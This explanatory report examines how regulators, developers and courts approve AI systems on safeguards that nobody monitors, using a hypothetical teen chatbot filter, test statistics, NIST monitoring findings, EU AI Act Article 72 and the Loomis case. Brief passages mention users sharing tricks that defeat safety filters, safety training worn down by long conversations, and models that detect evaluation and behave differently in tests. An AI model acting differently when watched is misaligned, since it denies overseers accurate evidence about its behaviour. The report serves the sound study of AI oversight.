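# Safeguards assumed rather than monitored in AI governance decisions

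## What does it mean to approve AI on an assumed safeguard?

People who decide whether an AI system may go into use usually judge it together with a *safeguard* (or mitigation), a measure meant to keep the system from doing harm, such as a filter, a human reviewer, a written warning or a software fix. Safeguards can be technical, human, procedural or legal. Decision-makers sometimes demand proof that the safeguard works, but often they accept the developer's description, and nobody measures the safeguard once the system is running.

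In a hypothetical case, a company wants to open its chatbot to users aged 13 to 17. The regulator worries that the chatbot will give some teenagers advice on how to starve or injure themselves. The company answers that a filter checks every reply before the user sees it and blocks the harmful ones. It submits a description of the filter and the results of one test on a few thousand short prompts, and the regulator approves the plan.

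The filter is the safeguard. The *premise* is the factual claim about the safeguard on which the decision depends, in this case that the filter blocks harmful advice. The regulator would have said no if it had thought this false. Its yes is an *approval*, which means any decision that lets an AI system into use or keeps it there, whether a licence, a clearance, a court ruling or a developer's own decision to release. *Monitoring* would mean measuring repeatedly whether the premise still holds while real teenagers use the real product. If nobody does that, the filter is an *assumed safeguard* even if it works perfectly well, because the term describes the state of the evidence.

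### Existence, operation and effect

"The filter works" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

- *Existence*: the filter is in place. An engineer can confirm this by looking, so long as "in place" means everywhere. A filter that covers the website but not the voice app exists for some users only.
- *Operation*: the filter runs as its designers intended and catches the kinds of reply they built it to catch.
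- *Effect*: fewer teenagers come to harm than would have without it.

A safeguard can exist and fail to operate. In one real example, from an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, developers had not anticipated that chatbot users would hold very long conversations, which wear down the model's safety training. A test on short prompts would miss this. A safeguard can also operate and have no effect. The essay mainly criticizes AI risk rules for pushing each company to reduce hazards (possibilities of future harm) in its own component while nobody checks whether the reductions add up to less harm. It compares this to the response to Hurricane Katrina, where the broken levee prompted a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. In the chatbot case, the filter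 might block every forbidden sentence and do nothing for the teenager who takes the same question to a different chatbot, and it might even block replies that contained a helpline number.

Financial auditors make a similar distinction. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Under its standard *AS 2201*, an auditor separately tests the design and operation of a company's internal controls, such as a rule that two people sign every large payment. To test the design, the auditor checks whether the control would prevent or detect a material error if competent people with the right authority followed it as written. To test the operation, the auditor checks whether they do follow it. The standard ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting the documents, and performing the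 control again. Asking staff is not enough on its own to conclude that a control is effective, and tests over a longer period count for more.

Security auditors sell the two kinds of assurance as separate products. A company that runs services for other companies can commission a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report to show its customers. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* explains that a Type 2 report assesses operating effectiveness over a period, commonly 12 months, while a Type 1 report does not assess it. It advises anyone who receives a Type 1 report to ask why the company chose that type. The regulator in the chatbot case has roughly the equivalent of a Type 1 report, since it holds a description and the result of a single test.

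Neither audit test fully covers effect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer with its definition of *security control assessment*, which covers whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". These three criteria match existence, operation and effect almost exactly. But the desired outcome here is that the system meets its security requirements, so if those requirements were badly chosen, a system can meet all three criteria and people can still get hurt.

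### From premise to correction

Suppose the filter fails in the autumn because the company switches to a new model whose phrasing the filter does not recognise. For anyone to fix this, six conditions must hold.

| Link | A working version | A broken version |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The filter blocks at least 95% of harmful replies to users under 18 | The approval mentions only "appropriate filtering", which no finding could contradict |
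| Indicator: a measured quantity that would change if the premise were false | The share of harmful replies that get past the filter | The number of replies the filter blocks, which rises and falls with traffic |
| Data | Each month the company labels a random sample of teenagers' conversations | The company deletes all conversations after a day, for privacy, and keeps no sample |
| Reader | A named official compares each month's figure with the last | The figures go to a mailbox that nobody opens |
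| Trigger: a value, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to act | If more than 5% get through, the regulator must open a review within two weeks | The figure creeps from 4% to 9%, and at each step officials agree to keep an eye on it |
| Power to act | The regulator can suspend teenagers' access | The regulator can send a letter |

If any link breaks, the permission stays in force based on what the company said at the start. This happens even if the last link breaks, when somebody has already checked the premise and found it false.

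Complaints are easy to collect, but they can be a misleading indicator of whether a safeguard works. Each one is an *incident report*, a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Suppose parents file 40 in March and 80 in June. If teenagers held three times as many conversations in June, the rate of complaints fell by a third even though the count doubled. Nobody can tell whether the filter is failing without the *denominator*, the total number of uses. Complaints also leave out most *near misses*, events in which the safeguard failed and no serious harm followed. For example, if a teenager reads a dangerous reply and shrugs it off, a parent has no reason to complain.

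Data are a weak point in practice, even where a regulator has demanded them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 further studies after approval, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compared AI incidents with the rules of several regulatory regimes and found that the largest gap was missing documentation. The formal rules existed, but the organisational routines behind them often did not. Because the analysis starts from incidents, it leaves out systems that caused no trouble and cannot show how common the gap is. It is better evidence of which link tends to fail when something has gone wrong. Some of the missing documents may also exist but be unavailable to outsiders.

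*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aircraft certification, traces the problem back to when requirements are written. In aviation, people decide what evidence will demonstrate compliance as they write the requirement, whereas in AI governance "deployment is assumed valid until something goes wrong", and people assemble the evidence only after someone questions the deployment.

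A trigger can also be a date or an event. A *sunset clause* ends a permission on a set date unless someone renews it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trigger based on events. It warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. It proposes that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key one fails. A finding about the chatbot's filter would then lapse on the day the company swapped the model. Any deficiencies found through measurement still need repair, and NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* counts such repairs among the outcomes of an assessment.

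### Who gives permission, and on what evidence

The chatbot company needed approval before it could start. Carpenter and Ezell call the full version of that arrangement *approval regulation*. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before going further and uses the data to decide whether it may proceed. Their model is the FDA's handling of new drugs. The tests and the veto strengthen each other. Because the firm needs approval, the regulator can dictate how it runs its trials. The firm also tests more than it otherwise would, since the regulator usually sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself. After approval, the FDA can still ask for new studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

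Much regulation involves checks or reporting without requiring approval first. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) gives the example of food, which the FDA largely inspects without approving products beforehand. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of certain powerful models to report test results, but gave the government no power to veto a model based on them.

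Under self-certification, the firm itself judges whether it has met the rules. The European Union's AI Act relies on this for most of the uses on its main list of high-risk systems, including hiring and education. Under *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, systems in points 2 to 8 of that list follow a procedure of "internal control". VDE, a German engineering association, notes that this procedure involves no notified body, the Act's term for an outside assessor. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the steps, in which the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation and checks its own design process. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that legislators have postponed the deadline for these systems by 16 months,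 to 2 December 2027. The law imposes duties and requires documentation, and a provider may follow the procedure conscientiously, but nobody else has to check that the system complies before it goes on sale.

A court comes to rely on an assumed safeguard in a different way. It rules on a dispute brought to it, using the evidence the parties present, and ordinarily does not run tests or monitor what happens after judgment.

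When a developer decides on its own to release a model, the same organisation claims that the safeguards work, judges that claim and stands to profit from the release. Many large developers publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which risks require which safeguards before they train, use or release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded these policies against fixed criteria. Under one framework, the company should deploy a system only if its safeguards "have proven effective in mitigating risks". The assessors found no such proof in the framework, and gave it 10% on that criterion and zero for outside verification. The framework also did not specify who would check the proof, which a general policy could naturally do even if it is perhaps an odd place to look for proof about a particular model.

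Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation fits the most advanced AI as things stand. A drug regulator evaluates a molecule that stays the same, and doctors have long known how to measure harms such as liver damage. But developers and their customers keep modifying AI models, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell also take no position on whether approval regulation is the best arrangement even for medicines.

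### Why decision-makers accept a description

The developer holds the information needed to check an assumed safeguard. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where US government agencies employ over 60,000 examiners, who can draw on hundreds if not thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter. Advanced AI has nothing similar, and its developers hesitate to share details of proprietary models. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of those details should stay confidential, so they want independent auditors with secure access instead of full publication. The auditors would still have to trust the company to some degree. Of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe, only the highest would let an auditor rule out material deception by the company, and the top two are not yet feasible.

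Firms have less reason to implement a safeguard thoroughly when outsiders cannot inspect it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models how AI vendors, their customers and a regulator interact, and predicts partial compliance where audit rights are weak. This is only a model's prediction, but it fits AI companies' uneven record on their voluntary commitments to the White House. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which firms adopt the committees and documents that satisfy a regulator without changing their practices or the risks.

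Measurement also costs money. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main expense in approval regulation is the experiments that come before the decision. Monitoring the chatbot means paying people to read and label teenagers' private conversations every month, which also reduces the teenagers' privacy. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges scholars who think that leaving risk management to companies is the only realistic course, given how much more expertise and money the companies have, but it argues that the companies' knowledge is necessary and not sufficient.

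Evidence that a safeguard works can also arrive late. A lender that uses AI to grant loans finds out months or years later which borrowers default. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) studies such systems and finds that governance frameworks lack methods of measurement that work before the true outcomes are known. Rare harms are as difficult to assess, because a first year without incidents may mean that the filter works, or that too few teenagers asked a question that would have tested it.

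The approval decision, meanwhile, has a deadline. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a legal deadline later had more market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Their explanation is that missed deadlines are visible and quickly punished, whereas the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and slow to appear. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern around informal deadlines, which no law imposes. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of drug approvals fell in December, and drugs that regulators approved before informal deadlines had more adverse effects.

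Cohen and colleagues note that other researchers have challenged the robustness of the earlier findings on legal deadlines. They add that they cannot tell whether the rush does harm on balance, because if regulators are generally too cautious, a hastier review may bring good drugs to patients sooner. Both studies are observational and concern medicines, so they make it plausible that deadlines would influence AI approvals but don't show how strongly.

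### Which premises deserve checking

Accepting a premise without checking it is often reasonable. The chatbot approval depends on dozens of such premises, including that the company trained its support staff, that the filter's supplier will stay in business, and that the age on each account is roughly right. A regulator who insisted on measuring every one would approve nothing, and teenagers who wanted help with algebra would be worse off.

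The PCAOB's auditing standard is a useful model for choosing which safeguards to check. Under it, an auditor tests the controls that matter to the conclusion, and need not test every control or redundant ones. The auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher. That risk combines the chance that the control fails with the chance that its failure would lead to a serious weakness. A history of errors or a change in the volume or nature of transactions raises the risk. Good results in past years can justify lighter testing, and a control need not be flawless to count as effective. The severity of a fault depends on what it could reasonably let through, even if nothing has got through yet.

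On those terms, the chatbot's filter needs monitoring because the approval depends on it, it can fail silently whenever the company changes the model, and a failure could lead to a death. The helpline number in the chatbot's warnings matters too, but calling it once and then every few months is enough to check that it is correct. The support staff's training can probably go unchecked while the filter's figures stay good. The ages on the accounts are harder to judge, because if many 12-year-olds are getting in, or many 15-year-olds have registered as adults, the filter's figures describe the wrong group of users.

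## What can testing before approval show, and what must be measured afterwards?

The chatbot company in the example gave the regulator a single test result, on a few thousand short prompts. Suppose the filter failed on none of 3,000 prompts. This would show that it probably fails less than once in 1,000 uses, provided that real use resembles the test. It wouldn't show that the filter never fails, though a regulator could easily read it that way. At 5 million uses a day, a failure rate just under one in 1,000 would still mean almost 5,000 failures every day.

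### The rule of three

If a safeguard fails on any one trial with probability *p*, the probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the next, and representative, meaning that they contain the same mix of situations as real use.

The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean test becomes. To find the largest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set that probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

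(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p* when *p* is small. This is the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. (That isn't quite the same as a 95% chance that the true rate lies below the bound. A regulator who had good reason to distrust the filter before the test should still distrust it somewhat afterwards.)

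| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 5 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50 |

To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials, a company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the company needs about 47,000 trials with no second failure to make the same claim. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* presents a formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the claim requires about 46,000 trials without a failure.

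Drug researchers use the rule too. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller after its approval, with a planned group of 1,250 patients who received the drug. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected some liver problems in such a group, so they added a comparison group of similar size. The chatbot's regulator would face the same difficulty with harm to teenagers. The 30,000 clean trials are evidence only that the filter operates. A count of injuries among users reveals little about the filter's effect unless somebody also counts injuries among similar teenagers who don't use the chatbot, because some teenagers would injure themselves either way.

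They also depend on how well the people or software grading them detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any "zero events" claim how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the graders notice only half of the filter's failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

### Failures too rare to test for

Testing cannot practically confirm a very low failure rate before approval. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure. Observing that failure would take an average of more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with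 10,000 copies running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment on six programs to examine whether developers could avoid this problem by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as the programmers removed bugs. Even if that trend continued to the target, finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

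Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). On their analysis, someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without a failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

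*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are no worse than human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in the United States. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years at 25 miles an hour, day and night. Most evidence about deaths therefore has to come from crash data collected after the cars are in use.

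Butler and Finelli rule out establishing such low failure rates by statistical testing, but this does not mean the software is unreliable. Aviation regulators still approve flight-control software, relying heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked it.

A chatbot filter is easier to test than a flight control system. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and that engineers can test quickly. Their million years of testing falls to 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second and the system gets one input a day. They did not think this helped much with real-time systems such as flight controls. But a developer can send thousands of prompts through a filter at once, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 is far less demanding than one in a billion, so developers can usually run enough trials to test a claim of that size.

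For the worst outcomes, the safeguard would still be an assumption when the product went on sale. To show that at most one conversation in a billion contributes to a death, the company would need 3 billion conversations without such a death. At 5 million conversations a day, that would take 600 days, so even perfect monitoring of every conversation could not confirm the claim until the product had been on sale for about 20 months.

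### When the trials do not resemble real use

The rule of three holds only if its two assumptions are met, and tests of AI safeguards often violate them. Independence is the easier one to overlook. Suppose the company produces its 30,000 prompts by rewording 300 originals. If the filter treats every rewording of a prompt alike, the company has in effect run only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

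Users who want to defeat the filter search for a prompt that works, then reuse it and post it online. If 5,000 of the day's 5 million uses involve a trick that works half the time, the trick causes 2,500 failures, five times as many as all the ordinary uses would cause at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. No number of ordinary test prompts would have predicted this. Hiring people to attack the filter before launch helps, because they may find the trick first. But the failure rate in use depends on how many users attack the filter and how skilled they are, so it can't be estimated from the share of the hired testers' attacks that succeed.

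The filter's overall failure rate can rise without any change to the filter if the population using it changes. Suppose it fails once in 20,000 uses in English and once in 500 in other languages. With 2% of uses in other languages, the overall rate is about 0.9 in 10,000, and the company's claim is true. If the chatbot becomes popular abroad and that share reaches 20%, the rate rises to 4.4 in 10,000.

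Updates cause a different problem, because each clean trial is evidence about the version the company tested. Strictly speaking, *n* goes back to zero when the company changes the model. A company that updates monthly would need 30,000 new trials a month, or a good reason to think that the update did not affect the filter.

Finally, a test may be unlike real use. Short prompts miss the failures that develop over long conversations. A test made up entirely of dangerous questions measures failures per dangerous question. Converting that into failures per day requires knowing how many dangerous questions teenagers ask, which the company learns only after launch. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add, in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests.

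A random sample of real conversations avoids most of these problems because it includes attackers and new users in their actual proportions and comes from the current version of the model. But the company can draw one only after the product is in use.

### What 5 million uses a day look like from outside

Regulators usually have reports from the public instead of such a sample. Suppose the filter's true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, 1% of failures cause harm, and people report 5% of the harms. (The percentages are invented.) With 5 million uses a day, the filter fails 500 times a day, and five of those failures cause harm. The regulator receives an average of one report every four days. Over a year, that is about 91 reports from 182,500 failures.

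Now suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times what the company claimed. If nothing else changes, the regulator receives five reports every two days, but other things do change, and the regulator may not know about them.

| Uses a day | True failure rate | Share of harms reported | Failures a day | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 500 | One every four days |
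| 5 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5,000 | Five every two days |
| 50 million | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5,000 | Five every two days |
| 5 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 | One every four days |

Without knowing how often a chatbot is used, a regulator who sees five reports every two days can't tell whether its filter is ten times worse than promised or the chatbot is ten times more popular than expected. Even if the regulator knows there are 5 million uses a day, one report every four days could mean that the filter works as claimed, or that it is ten times worse and the people harmed rarely report it. To tell these apart, the regulator also needs to know what share of harms people report. The share of failures that cause harm is just as uncertain.

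*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators advise against using the rate of spontaneous reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. When a side effect appears only in reports after approval, they advise companies to apply the rule of three to the patients they studied. This can make the side effect look more common than it is, but the number of patients is known. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries. If 99% of a city's people say they had none, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10% say so and the rest don't answer, we can conclude much less.

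AI companies hold the usage data needed as the denominator for rates of harm. In *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2024) divide the information that regulators lack into who uses AI systems, how they use them, and what harm results. They found that only surveys and data on online activity were available to show who uses the systems, and that companies cited competition and privacy as reasons not to disclose more. They point out that Britain's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from credit card providers. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to link all three kinds of information, which the table would require.

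Random sampling is more direct, and it can take fairly little staff time. Suppose the company has people read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations a month, and two or more failures trigger a review. If the filter works as claimed, the sample contains 0.3 failures on average and triggers an unnecessary review in about 4% of months. If the filter is ten times worse, the sample averages three failures and triggers a review in about 80% of months. With 30,000 conversations, the averages are three and 30, and the company is very unlikely to confuse the two cases. At a minute per conversation, the smaller sample takes 50 hours of reading a month and the larger one 500, for a product with 150 million uses a month.

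The readers have to be accurate, because if they wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 1,000, they will report about 30 false failures in the larger sample, as many as a filter ten times worse than claimed would produce. A second person therefore needs to check everything the first one flags. Reading teenagers' conversations also takes away some of their privacy, which is a reason to prefer the smaller sample if it is good enough.

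### What NIST heard about monitoring in practice

Few organisations seem to have settled on methods like this. *NIST AI 800-4* (Rao and colleagues, published by NIST in March 2026) collects the difficulties of measuring AI systems in use. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants. (These add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of over 250.) The staff also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The table below gives the question behind each category, with an example from the chatbot case.

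| Category | Question | A possible measurement for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of harmful replies that the filter misses |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Share of servers on which the filter is running |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Share of teenagers who understand the warnings |
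| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Number of known tricks that still defeat the filter |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Share of under-18 accounts with the required settings |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Self-injury among users and among similar non-users |

The six categories concern properties of the AI system. A safeguard can come up under any of them, but none is specifically about whether safeguards work. An organisation could therefore monitor in all six and still never measure whether the safeguards its approval depended on are working.

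Participants described problems at nearly every step of checking and correcting a premise. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Participants also said that they lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, that logs were scattered across many computers, and that they could not see what outside suppliers' applications did with their data. Privacy law and promises to business customers can also stop companies from sharing activity logs. Participants wanted thresholds for deviations from normal performance but were unsure what should happen once someone detected an anomaly. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

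Other difficulties have more to do with incentives. Participants mentioned the cost of monitoring, customers who would not pay for it, and a shortage of qualified staff. One said that an organisation could take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. Models that anyone can download are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

Participants discussed how people interact with AI systems proportionally more than the papers did, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. Such neglect would matter for any approval that depends on a human reviewer or a written warning.

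This is good evidence about what practitioners find hard, but weak evidence about how often they fail. Two of the workshops were by invitation, and the quotations come from notes, not recordings. Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring method or count how many organisations monitor their systems. Their literature search ended in June 2025, so it missed more than a year of work in a fast-moving field. But the most basic complaint, that trusted standards for monitoring do not exist, came up in both the workshops and the papers. It affects any law that requires monitoring without specifying how to do it.

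### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to set up and document a system for monitoring it after it goes on sale, in proportion to the technology and the risk. The provider must collect and analyse performance data from customers or other sources throughout the AI system's lifetime, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must follow a written plan included in the AI system's technical documentation. The Act separately requires providers to report serious incidents.

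Article 72 covers the uses on the Act's main high-risk list, such as hiring and education, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. It does not apply to AI in cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to the laws for those products. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also left machinery to its own rules, but it requires the European Commission to add requirements reflecting Article 72 to those rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The chatbot for teenagers would probably fall outside Article 72 because general conversation is not on the high-risk list.

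The amending regulation postponed the rules for the main list to December 2027 and those for products to 2 August 2028, but it named only three sections of the Act, and Article 72, which contains the monitoring duty, is in none of them. The duty therefore starts on the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, an entry in an online tracker of technology laws, lists it as in force from that day. The duty has little practical effect yet, because the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements that providers must check are both in the postponed sections. December 2027 is therefore the date that matters for most providers.

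Many systems will be exempt even then. If a provider sells the first unit of a system before the high-risk rules begin, it can go on selling identical units without meeting those rules unless the design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes much may never need a monitoring plan. Products that are redesigned often are more likely to lose the exemption, and their old test results also go out of date fastest.

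The requirements for the plan have become less prescriptive. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026, with a list of what every plan must contain. The European Union replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that this is three months before the main high-risk rules begin. The stated aim is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. This has some merit, since participants in the NIST workshops also found that monitoring depends heavily on how a system is used. But a voluntary template can't ensure that every plan names an indicator, a sample size or a trigger, and Article 72 requires none of them.

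Article 72 requires providers to monitor the system's performance. It doesn't mention safeguards, but it covers them indirectly, because providers must also keep checking compliance with requirements that include risk management and human oversight. If a hiring tool ranks applicants and a recruiter reviews every rejection, the provider clearly has to monitor how accurate the rankings are. It is much less clear whether the provider must also measure how often the recruiter catches a wrong rejection. The human oversight requirement is mainly that the provider design the tool so that a person can oversee it effectively. A provider could argue that a clear screen and a working override button are enough, while a strict authority could answer that oversight can't be called effective unless it is measured. The text allows both readings, and the Commission could favour the strict one in its guidance.

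The same amending regulation treats safeguards more directly in a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. If such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of a system built for other purposes, the provider may sell that system only with reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. The regulation's preamble describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. But the regulation sets no failure rate that would count as reliable and requires no regular sampling. The duty to correct failures applies to "observed or reported misuse", so a provider that doesn't look for failures may learn of them only from other people's reports.

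## What do courts accept as evidence that a safeguard works?

A court usually meets an AI system after somebody has put it to use and somebody else has complained. The judges run no tests of their own, and how much evidence they want from the two sides depends heavily on the legal question that the claimant raises. In the cases below, judges wanted proof that somebody had checked a tool when a statute obliged the body using it to check. Where the claim involved no such duty, they mostly accepted that a safeguard existed, or that it would work if people followed it. (These are only six cases, from three countries, and lawyers discuss them because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to what an average court would do.)

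### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Officials' sentencing report included scores from a commercial program called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal record and interview answers to rate, from 1 to 10, his risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and reoffending violently. A high score means that people with similar records and answers reoffended often. Loomis scored high on all three risks. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

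Loomis appealed, arguing that the secrecy of the COMPAS formula violated his right to due process. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether it was accurate. He also objected that scores drawn from group data gave too little information about him as an individual, and that the program took account of gender. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, the judges pointed out that Loomis had seen his scores and could check the facts behind them, which came largely from public records and his own answers. That is reasonable as to the inputs, but a program can still predict badly from correct facts. The judges knew that some other states had tested COMPAS on their own offenders and that Wisconsin had not finished doing so.

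They therefore allowed the scores with restrictions. A sentencing judge may consult them, for example, when deciding whether a low-risk offender can stay out of prison, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. And every sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, which tell the judge that:

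- Northpointe keeps secret how COMPAS weighs each factor.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
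- Northpointe designed COMPAS to help prison and probation staff with treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

The fourth warning is strange because the court recognised that the tool needed monitoring, but put this in a notice to sentencing judges, who have no means of monitoring it. The court expected officials to update the warnings as new evidence came in, but set no deadline for the Wisconsin study. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS yet had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

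The safeguard depends on judges giving the score roughly the weight it deserves after reading the warnings. Nobody had shown the court any evidence that they do.

### What happened when researchers tested the warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested whether such warnings affect bail decisions. They recruited 878 Americans who had served on juries or had similar jury experience, and showed them defendants from fifty past cases. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to reoffend, stated how confident they were, and decided whether to grant bail. In the main version, they first decided without the machine's prediction and then saw it. Because the researchers knew what each defendant had gone on to do, they could test whether the warnings improved decisions as well as whether they changed them.

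| Version of the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| The court's own warnings | Estimates and confidence changed. Bail decisions did not, and participants got no better at identifying who reoffended within two years |
| Warnings in plain language, with or without a statement that the predictions had low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| No initial decision before seeing the prediction | The warnings still did not affect bail decisions |
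| A larger share of violent crimes | Essentially the same |
| Feedback, and a reward for correct answers | A small effect, only weakly significant |
| Feedback and reward, plus strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, and they did so when it was closer to the truth |

Participants read the warnings and changed their estimates of the risk, but made the same decisions as before. The version of the warning strong enough to change decisions made people discard good advice. Engel and Grgić-Hlača call that effect counterproductive. A likely explanation is that a general warning doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. Someone who learns just that a tool is often wrong can only trust it less in every case, or trust it less when it contradicts their own hunch.

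Results from lay participants are good evidence about how people in general, including judges, respond to a notice of this kind, and legal training doesn't obviously remove the problem. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, found that German legal professionals gave longer sentences in a hypothetical case after rolling a high number on dice, even though they had every reason to ignore the number.

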